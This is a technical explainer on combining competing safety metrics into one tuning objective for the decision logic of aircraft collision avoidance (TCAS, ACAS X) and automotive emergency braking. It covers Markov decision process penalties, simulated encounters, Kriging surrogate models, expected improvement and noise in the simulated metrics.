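# Combining competing safety metrics into one objective when optimising the decision logic of autonomous systems

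## Decision logic that is judged by several safety metrics at once

In safety-critical systems that act on their own or tell a human operator how to act, the decision logic is the set of rules, table or trained network that maps the system's estimate of its situation to an action. In an aircraft collision avoidance system, the logic determines when to warn a pilot about another aircraft and whether to order a climb or a descent. Engineers develop such logic largely in simulation, because the accidents it should prevent are too rare and too dangerous to study in flight. They measure several metrics for each version of the logic, including how often the aircraft nearly collide, how often the system alerts unnecessarily and how often it contradicts its own earlier instruction. A version that improves one metric usually worsens another, but an optimisation algorithm needs a single number or an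 order of preference to rank the candidates. Designers therefore have to decide how to combine the metrics, and their decision largely determines which version is selected.

Engineers have documented this process most fully for aircraft collision avoidance. The first layer of protection is the design of the airspace, which puts eastbound and westbound flights at different altitudes, and the second is air traffic control. In their review *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) explain that an onboard system forms the last layer and is most active in the final minute before a possible collision. They put the current rate for jet transports at roughly one mid-air collision in 650 million flight hours, so engineers cannot tune the logic by waiting for accidents.

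### TCAS and its hand-written rules

Regulators now require the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). According to *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012), collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986 persuaded the US Congress that airliners needed TCAS, and large passenger and cargo aircraft now carry it worldwide. TCAS tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders. When it predicts danger, it issues an advisory, which is an instruction to the pilot such as "descend".

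TCAS uses a set of rules to choose its advisory. It first extends the paths of both aircraft in straight lines. If the time to closest approach and the predicted miss distance are both small enough, it projects a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming that the pilot responds after five seconds, and picks the direction that leaves more vertical distance. It then compares advisories of different strength in that direction and selects the weakest one that gives enough separation. Katz and colleagues give an example in which TCAS has chosen to pass below the other aircraft and needs 400 ft of separation. Limiting the climb to 500 ft per minute, or stopping it altogether, would leave too little separation. A descent at 1,500 ft per minute is enough, so TCAS issues that advisory and keeps the steeper descent at 2,500 ft per minute in reserve.

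Many further rules compensate for noisy sensors and the varied behaviour of pilots, and govern when TCAS strengthens, weakens or reverses an advisory. Simulation studies that Katz and colleagues cite estimate that TCAS cuts the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 when one of the two aircraft carries it, and by about 62 when both do and their pilots respond. But the rules interact, so engineers find it hard to predict how changing one will affect the rest. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that the latest version, 7.1, took nearly six years to develop and validate although it contained few changes.

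### Why the metrics compete

Michael Castle, an engineer advising the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), told a safety forum that designers of collision avoidance logic could build "a perfectly safe system that just alerted [pilots] all the time" (Flight Safety Foundation, 2014). In theory, such a system would keep aircraft from ever coming near each other, but it would also make them leave their assigned altitudes repeatedly for no reason, and crews would soon start ignoring the alerts.

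TCAS already shows a milder form of the problem. Holland and colleagues found that more than 80 per cent of recorded TCAS alerts in busy US terminal areas came during normal operations, about half of them when one aircraft was deliberately passing another with 500 ft of vertical separation in visual conditions. Smith (2013) reports in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization for Closely Spaced Parallel Operations through Surrogate Modeling* that alerts near closely spaced parallel runways come so often that pilots frequently switch the advisories off during the approach. Too many alerts therefore eventually reduce safety as well as convenience, because pilots lose the protection of the advisories they switch off. A needless manoeuvre can also move an aircraft closer to a third one.

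Reversals, in which an advisory contradicts the one before it, can also either harm or improve safety. A pilot who hears "climb" and then "descend" may become confused or lose trust in the system, so designers try to keep reversals rare. Yet some encounters require one. In 2002 two aircraft with TCAS collided over Überlingen, Germany. TCAS had told one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the first crew followed a controller's instruction and descended too. Kochenderfer and colleagues argue in their 2012 article that TCAS could have prevented the collision by reversing its advisory to the second crew, which was obeying TCAS. A logic that never issued reversals would score very well on reversal rate but would fail in such a case.

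### ACAS X and the table of costs

In 2009, the FAA began formal research on a successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), which has since become an international standard. ACAS X replaces most of the hand-written rules with a large table that lists, for each situation, the expected cost of each available advisory and of issuing none. The system picks the action with the lowest cost. In one of Castle's examples, issuing no advisory had a cost of 0.8 and a "level off" advisory had a cost of 0.1, so ACAS X told the pilot to level off.

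The numbers come from a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of a problem in which someone must act repeatedly under uncertainty. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) give the usual definition in *Adaptive Stress Testing*. The process has a set of states S, a set of actions A, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward R(s, a) for taking that action in that state, and a factor that discounts later rewards. For simulations that end after a limited number of steps, they set this factor to 1, which means no discounting. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state must contain whatever matters from the past.

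For vertical manoeuvres, ACAS X describes the state with five variables: the relative altitude of the two aircraft, the vertical speed of each, the previous advisory, and the time until they lose horizontal separation. The actions are the advisories. The probabilities account for random vertical acceleration by the intruder and an uncertain delay before the pilot responds. The rewards are mostly penalties. In Castle's account, a near mid-air collision (NMAC) has a weight of −1 and an alert has a weight of −0.01, while reaching "clear of conflict" has a bonus of 0.0001. Strengthening an advisory and reversing it carry further penalties.

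Dynamic programming, a method that works backwards from the end of the problem, turns this description into the table. Writing C(s, a) for the immediate cost, the negative of the reward, the computation for each state and action is

J(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · min J(s′, a′)

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′ and the minimum over all actions a′ available there. The computation starts at the moment of closest approach, where the outcome is known: a high cost if the aircraft are on top of each other, none if they are apart. It then steps back to the preceding moment, averages the costs of the states that might follow each action, adds the cost of the action itself and records the total. Repeating the step covers every possible trajectory without listing any of them. The 2012 article by Kochenderfer and colleagues speaks of as many as 10 million states, a computing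 time of about ten minutes on one processor thread of a desktop machine, and a table of some 300 megabytes.

As an invented example, suppose that only one decision remains and that the penalty is 1 for an NMAC and 0.01 for an alert. If the chance of an NMAC is 3 per cent without an advisory and 0.5 per cent after "climb", the expected penalty is 0.03 without an advisory and 0.01 + 0.005 = 0.015 with the climb, so the logic chooses the climb. If the chance without an advisory is only 0.8 per cent, the expected penalty of staying silent is 0.008, and no advisory can do better because the alert penalty alone is 0.01. The alert penalty therefore determines how much an advisory must lower the probability of an NMAC before the logic will issue it. At 0.01, the reduction must exceed one percentage point.

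Waiting is useful when the system still has several decisions left to make. When the intruder is at nearly the same altitude and still some way off, the optimised table often delays the alert until it is clearer which aircraft will end up above the other. This avoids some alerts altogether and keeps the system from committing to a direction it would later have to reverse. The older system, TCAS, does not delay alerts in this way, and Kochenderfer and colleagues note that the delay surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years.

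The exact state is unknown in flight, so the surveillance module supplies a set of possible states with their probabilities. Once per second, ACAS X uses these probabilities to average the tabulated costs over the possible states, then chooses an advisory.

### Simulated encounters and what the metrics stand for

Analysts measure a table's performance by simulating encounters between aircraft. The simulator draws these from an encounter model, a probabilistic model usually fitted to radar data. The current US models are based on nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. As Katz and colleagues describe them, they often consist of two Bayesian networks, which are graphs recording which variables depend on which. One network generates the starting positions and speeds, and the other advances them step by step, preserving patterns such as the higher speed of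 aircraft at higher altitudes. The simulator runs each encounter with and without the collision avoidance system. Measuring an event with a probability of one in a billion takes billions of encounters. Analysts reduce the number by drawing dangerous encounters more often than they occur and weighting the results to correct for this.

The metrics that matter most for tuning are the following.

| Metric | How analysts compute it | What it stands in for |
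|---|---|---|
| NMAC rate | Share of encounters in which the aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically of each other | Collisions |
| Risk ratio | Probability of an NMAC with the system, divided by the probability without it | The safety benefit of carrying the system |
| Alert rate | Share of encounters in which the system issues an advisory, often counted only where there was no real danger | Disruption of traffic, distraction and loss of trust |
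| Reversal rate | Share of encounters in which an advisory contradicts the one before it | Confusion and mistrust among pilots |
| Altitude-crossing rate | Share of encounters in which an advisory sends the aircraft through the other's altitude before closest approach | Manoeuvres that pilots are reluctant to fly, such as a climb towards an aircraft above |

These metrics are all proxies for what designers ultimately care about. The NMAC is a convenient substitute for a collision because a simulator can treat each aircraft as a point. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one in ten NMACs is an actual collision. The reversal and crossing rates are less direct proxies, since they count events that pilots dislike, and the analyst must decide how much that dislike matters.

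The risk ratio needs some care. Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues (2010), in *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*, sort simulated encounters by whether an alert was necessary, whether the system issued one and whether a conflict followed, a conflict being their general term for an NMAC. An alert counts as necessary if the same encounter, run without the system, ends in a conflict. If every encounter is equally likely, the ratio is

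risk ratio = (missed + late + induced) / (missed + late + correctly resolved)

"Missed" encounters get no alert and end in conflict, "late" ones get an alert that fails to prevent the conflict, and "induced" ones end in conflict only because the system intervened. Induced conflicts count only in the numerator of the risk ratio, so a sufficiently bad system can have a ratio above 1. TCAS on one aircraft is estimated to reduce risk by a factor of 8, which corresponds to a ratio of about 0.125.

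By the same definitions, an alert is both successful and unnecessary if the aircraft stay apart and would have done so without it. The 2010 study ran a simplified TCAS through 10,000 encounters per setting, and most of the alerts were successful and most were unnecessary. TCAS is designed to keep more vertical separation than the 100 ft that defines an NMAC, and this extra margin leads to more alerts.

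Every metric also depends on the encounters used to calculate it. Holland and colleagues estimated the risk ratio from millions of encounters drawn from a model, but took their alert metrics mainly from more than 100,000 recorded encounters in 21 busy terminal areas. The recorded encounters are realistic, but they are in the data because TCAS issued an alert, so replaying them shows which alerts a new logic would remove and very little about alerts it might add where TCAS issued none. Separate models of particular procedures fill part of this gap. A good average across all encounters can also hide a bad result in one type of encounter. In the 2012 evaluation, an early version of ACAS X issued 40 per cent fewer alerts than TCAS overall but 2,783 more in approaches to parallel runways, which the model used for its optimisation did not represent.

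### Reward parameters, metrics and the tuning objective

Reward parameters, metrics and the tuning objective each put some value on collisions and alerts, so they need to be distinguished. Reward parameters are the penalties that the designer adjusts inside the Markov decision process, such as the 0.01 for an alert. Metrics are the rates that the simulator outputs for a finished table. The tuning objective is a single number, computed from the metrics, that an optimiser uses to rank finished tables.

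The 2010 study by Kochenderfer and colleagues followed a change from the first of these to the second in a deliberately simple setting. Two aircraft approach head-on, twenty seconds from closest approach, and the system can order one climb or one descent. A conflict costs 1 and an alert costs λ. The team varied λ from zero to one, computed a new table for each value and ran 10,000 encounters with it. With alerts almost free, up to 99 per cent of encounters passed without conflict, at the price of constant alerting. With alerts so expensive that the system almost never issued one, the figure was about 80 per cent, the same as with no system at all. (The encounters were unusually dangerous by design.)

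In another invented example, a designer halves the alert penalty from 0.01 to 0.005. Dynamic programming produces a new table, in which an advisory is justified if it lowers the probability of an NMAC by half a percentage point, so the logic alerts earlier and in more situations. In 10,000 simulated encounters, NMACs fall from 20 to 15, alerts rise from 1,500 to 2,300, and reversals rise from 40 to 55 because early alerts are more often wrong about the direction. The tuning objective counts 200 points for each NMAC, 1 for each alert and 5 for each reversal, and lower scores are better. The old table scores 5,700 and the new one 5,575, so the optimiser selects the new one. If an NMAC counts 100 points instead, the scores are 3,700 and 4,075, and the optimiser selects the old one. Changing the points reverses the ranking without altering either table or its simulation results.

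In the head-on problem of 2010, designers could write the trade-off they wanted into the reward parameters once and leave it there. The expected cost of a logic in that problem is the probability of a conflict plus λ times the probability of an alert, so dynamic programming already minimises a sensible score. No other logic can have the same alert rate and fewer conflicts, because its expected cost would then be lower than the minimum. But Kochenderfer and colleagues doubted that people can readily think in relative costs, and suggested choosing the λ that leads to the desired level of safety, which means that even in this problem a reward parameter is set by looking at a metric.

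In a realistic system, the logic table is optimal only for the simplified aircraft and pilots in the decision process, whereas the metrics come from more detailed simulations and recorded traffic. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer point out in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* that a logic optimised for pilots who always respond in the same way can be less safe when real pilots respond differently. Some metrics also have no matching penalty. During the fifteen-month tuning of ACAS X, the first three versions alerted less often than TCAS but ordered more climbs and descents, the most disruptive kinds of alert. The developers identified this problem and its solution from the metrics, because the original penalties did not distinguish sharply enough between disruptive and mild advisories. They raised the general alert penalty and added one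 that grew with the difference between the advisory and the aircraft's current vertical speed. Later versions replaced many of the climbs and descents with milder advisories.

### The same structure on the road and in the control room

Automatic emergency braking in cars involves the same choice. The logic estimates whether the car is about to hit something and brakes if the driver does not. If it brakes on weaker evidence, it prevents more crashes, but it also brakes more often for a shadow or a parked car at the edge of a bend, which alarms the driver and risks a rear-end collision. A penalty for braking would be a reward parameter, the crash rate and the false-braking rate would be metrics, and a rule for trading one against the other would be the tuning objective. No setting can prevent every crash because, as Lee and colleagues observe, an oncoming car can swerve into the lane at the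 last moment and leave no way to avoid it.

Since the 1970s, air traffic control has used ground-based computers that project the current paths of aircraft and warn the controller of a coming conflict. Projecting further ahead catches more true conflicts but also flags pairs of aircraft that would have turned or levelled off in time. Because of this trade-off between missed and false alerts, researchers have tuned such systems as problems with several objectives. The designer typically adjusts look-ahead times and distance thresholds, without using a Markov decision process, but still has to measure the resulting rates of missed and false alerts and needs a way to decide which combination is better.

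## Fitting a surrogate model to the simulator and choosing what to simulate next

Measuring these rates takes so much computing that an optimiser can test only a limited number of settings. In *Multi-Objective Optimization of Next-Generation Aircraft Collision Avoidance Software*, Lepird (2015) needed about 20 minutes on 512 computing nodes to evaluate one set of penalties for ACAS X, because every change requires a new logic table and a new run through the simulated encounters. A genetic algorithm, which breeds each batch of settings from the best of the previous batch, would be far too slow. Running 50 batches of 100 settings would require 5,000 evaluations, taking 69 days at 20 minutes each, or 87 days at the 25 minutes that Lepird gives elsewhere in the thesis.

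Gradient descent needs fewer evaluations because it moves step by step in whatever direction lowers the score. But the score of a collision avoidance logic can have several low points as the penalties vary, and gradient descent stops at the first one it reaches. A genetic algorithm can escape a poor low point, but it keeps no record of earlier batches, so it may evaluate more points in a region it has already left.

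Surrogate modelling uses every result so far to choose the next setting to simulate. The analyst simulates a few widely spread settings and fits a fast statistical approximation, the surrogate model, to their scores. An algorithm then searches the surrogate for the most promising untested setting, the simulator evaluates it, and the analyst refits the surrogate with the new result. The thesis by Smith on closely spaced parallel runways applied this loop to ACAS X and gives enough detail to follow each step. Below, a lower tuning objective is better.

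### Choosing the parameters and the first settings

The number of settings needed to cover a region grows quickly with the number of parameters. Trying every combination of five values takes 3,125 evaluations for five parameters and 390,625 for eight. ACAS X had 46 design parameters when Smith tuned it. He picked eight from knowledge of the system, then screened them by moving one at a time and recording the mean and standard deviation of the changes in each metric. A large mean shows that the parameter matters, and a large standard deviation shows that its effect depends on the other parameters.

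One of the eight parameters, a penalty for telling a slowly climbing or descending pilot to maintain vertical speed, had no measurable effect on either collision risk or alert rate. Another sets how many seconds the logic may keep issuing advisories once the aircraft are horizontally close. It raised the alert rate by 0.44 on average over the range tested. Its effect on risk had a mean of −0.068 and a standard deviation of 0.082, so the benefit varied greatly with the other settings, and tuning the parameters one at a time would have been unreliable. Of the five parameters kept after screening, only the alert penalty is strictly a reward parameter. The other four set distances and times inside the logic, but the optimiser treats all five alike.

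A designer can sometimes remove a parameter without screening. *Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System* (2022) tunes a system whose logic is a trained network. It fixes the NMAC reward at −1 to reduce the number of search points, and varies three other rewards between −1 and 0. This loses nothing, because multiplying all rewards by the same positive number leaves the best action in every state unchanged.

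For the first simulations, Smith used a Latin hypercube of 40 points, which divides the range of each parameter into 40 equal intervals and places exactly one point in each interval. A grid with two values for each of five parameters takes 32 evaluations and gives no information about the values in between. Some Latin hypercubes cover the parameter space poorly, such as one with all its points along a diagonal, so he optimised the arrangement with a criterion that favours points far apart.

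### Predicting the score of an untested setting

The surrogate in both theses is a Kriging model, named after a method from geostatistics for predicting the concentration of a mineral at one place from core samples taken at others. It treats the unknown scores as a Gaussian process, which means that the scores at any group of settings have a joint normal distribution and that nearby settings have similar scores. For two settings x and x′, the correlation between their scores is

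r(x, x′) = exp(−Σ θⱼ |xⱼ − x′ⱼ|^pⱼ)

where the sum runs over the parameters j. If θⱼ is large, the correlation falls off quickly along parameter j, so even a small change in that parameter can alter the score. The exponent pⱼ, between 1 and 2, controls how smooth the surface is. Smith fitted it separately for each parameter, while Lepird fixed it at 2.

Suppose that the simulator has returned scores for n settings. Write y for the column of scores, R for the n × n table of correlations between the settings, and 1 for a column of ones. For given values of θ and p, the most likely mean and variance of the process are

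µ̂ = (1ᵀR⁻¹y) / (1ᵀR⁻¹1)

σ̂² = (y − 1µ̂)ᵀR⁻¹(y − 1µ̂) / n

The analyst then chooses the θ and p that maximise the log-likelihood of the observed scores, which apart from constants is

ln L = −(n/2) ln σ̂² − ½ ln det R

The first term penalises a surface that is too smooth for the observed scores, while the second favours strong correlations and hence a smooth surface. No formula gives the best values directly, so Smith searched for them with a genetic algorithm, trying values of θ from 0.001 to 1,000. A genetic algorithm is practical because each trial involves only matrix arithmetic and no simulated flights.

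With these values in hand, the surrogate predicts the score at an untested setting x and the variance of that prediction:

ŷ(x) = µ̂ + rᵀR⁻¹(y − 1µ̂)

ŝ²(x) = σ̂²(1 − rᵀR⁻¹r)

Here r is the column of correlations between x and the n simulated settings.

An invented example with one parameter illustrates the formulas. The simulator returned 1.4 at setting 0 and 1.0 at setting 1, with θ = 1 and p = 2. The correlation between the two scores is exp(−1), or 0.37, the fitted mean is 1.2 and the fitted standard deviation is 0.25. At setting 1, the surrogate predicts the known score of 1.0 with no uncertainty. Halfway between the settings, it predicts 1.20 with a standard deviation of 0.08. At setting 2, outside the range of the data, it predicts 1.09 and the standard deviation rises to 0.23. Further out, the prediction approaches the mean of 1.2 and the standard deviation approaches its maximum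 of 0.25.

### Choosing the next setting by expected improvement

The next simulation could test the setting with the lowest predicted score or the one with the greatest uncertainty. Lepird explains that neither rule is adequate by itself. Always choosing the lowest prediction gives decent results quickly but tends to get stuck at a local minimum, while always choosing the most uncertain setting produces an accurate surrogate but never uses it to find a good design.

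Both theses instead maximise the expected improvement, which is the average amount by which a setting would beat the best score so far, counting failure to beat it as zero. With y_min for the best score so far,

EI(x) = (y_min − ŷ) Φ(z) + ŝ φ(z), where z = (y_min − ŷ) / ŝ

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and φ is its density. Engineering texts often write Φ(z) as ½ + ½ erf(z/√2), where erf is the error function. The first term grows as the predicted score improves, and the second grows with the uncertainty of the prediction.

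Suppose the best (lowest) score so far is 1.0. Setting A has a predicted score of 1.1 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and setting B has a predicted score of 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.05. For A, z is −0.33 and the expected improvement is −0.1 × 0.369 + 0.3 × 0.377 = 0.076. For B, z is 1 and the expected improvement is 0.05 × 0.841 + 0.05 × 0.242 = 0.054. The optimiser therefore simulates A, although its predicted score is worse than the best so far. A has only a 37 per cent chance of beating 1.0, against 84 per cent for B, but could beat it by much more. A rule that maximised the probability of improvement would choose B and probably gain very little.

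A bad result at A is still useful, because the refitted surrogate then has a high score at A and less uncertainty around it. The expected improvement there falls, and the search moves elsewhere. Expected improvement has many peaks across the range of settings, so Lepird uses another genetic algorithm on the surrogate to find a high one.

### Tuning ACAS X for parallel runways

Smith used this loop to tune ACAS Xo, the variant of ACAS X for special procedures, for aircraft landing side by side on runways 3,000 ft apart. He built 100,000 encounters by pairing tracks from a library of about 140,000 recorded approaches in poor visibility. Without a collision avoidance system, 1,429 of the encounters ended in an NMAC. His objective was 0.95 times the risk ratio plus 0.05 times the nuisance alert rate, which he defined as the share of encounters without an NMAC in which the system alerted.

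After the 40 initial settings he ran 80 more, each chosen by expected improvement. The whole search took 120 evaluations, or 12 million simulated encounters. That would take 40 hours at 20 minutes per evaluation, the rate in Lepird's later work. The search alternated between refining known good regions and trying new ones. For instance, evaluations 55 to 57 used fairly similar settings and lowered the objective from 0.0102 to 0.0094. Evaluation 58 produced too many alerts and scored 0.0111, after which the search moved to a different region. The best setting came at evaluation 103, with an objective of 0.0078.

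| Parameter | Range searched | Best setting | Change from ACAS Xa, the version for general use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for issuing an alert | 0.0025 to 0.0050 | 0.0038 | +50% |
| Seconds of continued alerting in horizontal conflict | 4 to 7 | 5 | +67% |
| Horizontal distance that the logic treats as a conflict | 200 to 400 ft | 278 ft | −72% |
| Vertical distance that the logic treats as a conflict | 0 to 100 ft | 90 ft | −10% |
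| Range below which the logic also uses vertical data to estimate the time to conflict | 1,500 to 2,500 ft | 2,000 ft | −33% |

An expert could probably have guessed the direction of each change, as Smith observes, but would have been unlikely to guess its size. He also restored the old values one at a time. The old range threshold raised the nuisance alert rate from 12.9 to 70.9 per cent, and the old horizontal distance raised it to 51.6 per cent. The old, shorter period of continued alerting lowered the rate slightly, to 10.7 per cent, but raised the number of NMACs from 2 to 10.

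He then compared the tuned logic with TCAS on the tuning encounters and on two sets he had generated from a separate statistical model of approaches.

| Encounter set | NMACs with no system | NMACs, tuned ACAS X and TCAS | Nuisance alert rate, tuned ACAS X and TCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded tracks, used for tuning | 1,429 | 2 and 7 | 12.9% and 35.8% |
| Generated, with frequent blunders | 877 | 1 and 2 | 2.2% and 13.3% |
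| Generated, lateral deviations only | 156 | 3 and 17 | 4.2% and 18.1% |

On the tuning set, reversals fell from 2,283 encounters with TCAS to 236, although the objective did not include them. Alerts fell sharply in all three sets. The safety advantage on the tuning set is based on very few events. Each system missed two encounters in which aircraft converged slowly below the altitude at which alerts are switched off. Excluding these, there were five NMACs with TCAS and none with the tuned logic. The third set is better evidence of a safety advantage, because TCAS left or caused 14 more NMACs there and the optimiser had never used those encounters.

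The tuned logic still had weaknesses that the averages did not show. When Smith simulated one aircraft turning towards the other at 3 degrees per second in the least favourable position, the logic alerted after 10 seconds. It needed to alert within 9, and the aircraft passed only 63 ft apart vertically.

His results also show where a smooth surrogate fits badly. When the logic's vertical threshold for a conflict was within about a foot of zero, the risk ratio could jump from a few thousandths to between 0.24 and 0.54, presumably because the logic then counted almost nothing as a conflict. Nine of the 80 additional evaluations fell in this region, including evaluation 117, near the end of the search. Kriging assumes that neighbouring settings have similar scores, so it can misjudge both sides of such a jump.

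The way failed simulations are scored can create the same difficulty artificially. In *Benchmark of Bayesian Optimization and Metaheuristics for Control Engineering Tuning Problems* (2022), some test problems give every failed run a fixed score, while others calculate the score from the data gathered before the failure. A fixed score is simple, but it produces a flat area with a sharp edge in the objective. If the score depends on how far the run got, the surrogate can learn which direction leads away from failure.

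### Noise in the simulated metrics

The formulas above treat each score as exact, but a metric estimated from random encounters varies from one run to the next. If the true NMAC rate is 0.001 per encounter, 50,000 encounters produce 50 NMACs on average, with a standard deviation of about √50, or 7. The relative standard error is therefore 14 per cent. This error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of NMACs, so reducing it to 1 per cent would take about 10,000 NMACs, or 10 million encounters, for each setting.

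Noise of this size can easily reverse the order of two good settings. Suppose one setting produces 50 NMACs and another 45, each in its own random sample. The difference of 5 has a standard error of √95, or nearly 10, so it is almost no evidence that the second setting is safer.

Running every setting through the same encounters makes comparisons more precise. If 43 encounters end in an NMAC under both settings, 7 only under the first and 2 only under the second, the totals are again 50 and 45. But the 43 shared NMACs cancel out, so only the 9 encounters with different outcomes contribute noise, and the standard error of the difference falls to √9, or 3. Smith used one fixed set of 100,000 encounters throughout his search. With a fixed set, however, the optimiser can adapt the logic to that set's peculiarities, in which case the winning design's score overstates its performance.

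Even with a fixed set of encounters, the simulation has other random elements. Smith added random errors to each aircraft's measurements of the other, with a standard deviation of 50 ft in range and 10 degrees in bearing. Two of his separate searches tested the same setting, to the precision printed in his tables. It produced 21 NMACs and a nuisance alert rate of 7.4 per cent in one search, and 24 NMACs and a rate of 7.2 per cent in the other. Different random sensor errors would explain this, but so would a change in the software between the searches.

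The discrepancy in the alert rate is twice the gap between the two best settings in his main search, evaluations 103 and 68. Both left two NMACs, and their nuisance alert rates were 12.9 and 13.0 per cent. But their parameters were very different. The vertical conflict distance was 90 ft in one and 5 ft in the other, and the alert penalty was 0.0038 in one and 0.0050 in the other. The search found a broad group of good settings, and the data do not support a firm choice between these two.

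Oversampling dangerous encounters, known as importance sampling, reduces the noise in rare metrics. If p(x) is the probability of encounter x in real traffic and q(x) is its probability in the sample, each encounter receives the weight w(x) = p(x)/q(x), and the estimated NMAC rate is

(1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) I(xᵢ)

where I is 1 if the encounter ends in an NMAC and 0 otherwise. Suppose that 1 per cent of encounters are of a dangerous type, that 10 per cent of these end in an NMAC, and that no others do. Sampling as in real traffic, 50,000 encounters contain about 500 dangerous ones and 50 NMACs. If the analyst makes half the sample dangerous, it contains about 2,500 NMACs, each with a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. The estimate is 2,500 × 0.02 / 50,000 = 0.001, as before, but the relative standard error drops from 14 to about 2 per cent.

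However, the new sample makes the estimate of the alert rate less precise, because unnecessary alerts happen mostly in ordinary encounters and the sample contains only about half as many of those. The method also depends on knowing in advance which encounters are dangerous. If the analyst rarely sampled a type of encounter that turns out to be dangerous, a few encounters with very large weights can dominate the result.

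Smith also sampled dangerous approaches more often, favouring tracks with large deviations by a factor of up to 1,000, but he counted the resulting NMACs without weights. That makes sense for a stress test, and he acknowledges that the set does not represent a realistic distribution of encounters. The risk ratio of 0.0014 therefore describes the stress test, not normal operations. The sampling also influenced the winning logic. For aircraft at the same altitude, the tuned logic alerted out to 2,125 ft and TCAS to 1,375 ft, and he attributes the larger radius partly to the frequent blunders in the tuning set.

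The surrogate can also allow for noise directly. Ordinary Kriging passes exactly through every simulated score, including a lucky one, and expected improvement then measures every other setting against it. The usual correction adds a small number to the diagonal of R, which lets the surface pass near the scores instead of through them. When the logic is a trained network, training twice with the same reward parameters can produce different policies, and an unstable policy can distort the surrogate's predictions across a whole region.

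### Surrogates for cars

In *A Method for the Simulation-Based Parameter Optimization of Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems*, Audi engineers Hierlinger, Dirndorfer and Neuhauser compared several kinds of surrogate on an automatic emergency braking system. They tuned 18 parameters that determine when the system brakes. They simulated 74 scenarios from Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars, and calculated two penalties between 0 and 1. The safety penalty depends on the speed at impact. The customer acceptance penalty rises when the car brakes earlier than necessary or stops at an awkward distance from the obstacle.

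They simulated 700 settings from a Latin hypercube and fitted four types of surrogate to each cost: Kriging, radial basis functions, a quadratic function and a neural network. An optimiser then searched each surrogate for the best settings. With every type except Kriging, it found settings with predicted costs below zero, which are impossible. Because an optimiser searches for the lowest prediction, it tends to find settings where the surrogate underestimates the cost.

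Kriging's predictions were more plausible but also too optimistic. At its best setting for equal weights, it predicted a safety cost of 0.117 and an acceptance cost of 0.061, but the simulator returned 0.131 and 0.110. The engineers describe the discrepancy in acceptance cost as an error of about 5 per cent, which is correct relative to the full scale from 0 to 1, but the prediction was almost half below the simulated value.

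Adding simulations during the search worked better. The best optimiser that Hierlinger and colleagues tried updated a radial-basis surrogate as it ran and converged after about 300 evaluations. Their simulations also needed much less computation than those for ACAS X. Running 700 evaluations of 74 scenarios took 7.5 hours on one eight-core workstation. But all 74 scenarios would end in a collision, so the acceptance cost measured braking too early in real emergencies, and the optimisation did not test how often the car would brake for no reason.

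*Robust Design and Analysis of Automotive Collision Avoidance* (Sjöberg, 2017), a study for Volvo, tunes a simplified algorithm that mimics the company's collision avoidance system. Its surrogate uses radial basis functions, placing a bump-shaped function at every simulated setting and adding the bumps together, with heights chosen so that the total matches each simulated result. Kriging makes predictions of the same form, but its probabilistic model also gives the uncertainty that expected improvement needs. Sjöberg first excluded all settings that could cause an unwanted intervention, such as unnecessary braking, under a chosen set of realistic uncertainties. He then searched the remaining settings for those that best prevented collisions. Sjöberg's method found a satisfactory setting for the simplified problem, and the study presents it as a promising foundation for tuning the real system.

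Another approach is to replace part of the simulator. In *GAS*, Joshi, Hsieh and colleagues (2022) did this for a small farm vehicle that steers between rows of crops using a camera and a neural network. Generating and processing the images took more than 99 per cent of the simulation time. They sampled images on a grid of 121 vehicle positions and headings, modelled the distribution of the network's errors, and approximated the whole vehicle with a polynomial. Across five driving and flying scenarios, the polynomials estimated the probability of remaining safe 3.7 times faster on average, and closely matched the original simulation in at least 97 per cent of time steps. They did not tune any decision logic, but a tuning loop could reuse the model of the camera's errors because it remains valid when the designer changes the steering rules.

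Engineers can use the same loop to find difficult test cases for a fixed logic. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) varies three parameters of a traffic scenario to find critical situations, such as those where the car moves far sideways. The surrogate then approximates how badly that one logic performs in each scenario, instead of how well each candidate logic performs over all scenarios, as it does in tuning.

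### One surrogate for the score or one for each metric

Smith fitted his surrogate directly to the tuning objective. This requires only one model, and expected improvement applies to it without modification. The disadvantage is that changing the weights requires more evaluations. Smith tested six weightings of risk ratio and nuisance alerts and ran 80 additional evaluations for each, 480 in total.

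The alternative is to fit a separate surrogate to each metric and combine their predictions. If the tuning objective is a weighted sum with weights wₘ, and the surrogate for metric m predicts ŷₘ with variance ŝₘ², then the predicted score is Σ wₘŷₘ. Its variance is Σ wₘ²ŝₘ² if the prediction errors for the metrics are independent. The designer can change the weights and recalculate both numbers for every setting without running the simulator again.

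Suppose the surrogates predict 17 NMACs, 1,700 alerts and 46 reversals in 10,000 encounters, with standard deviations of 3, 60 and 4. If an NMAC counts 200 points, an alert 1 and a reversal 5, the predicted score is 5,330 with a standard deviation of about 603. If an NMAC counts 100 points instead, the predicted score is 3,630 with a standard deviation of about 307. In both cases nearly all the uncertainty comes from the NMACs, so the analyst should simulate more dangerous encounters. A surrogate fitted to the total score would at best show the same overall uncertainty, and the analyst couldn't tell which metric it came from.

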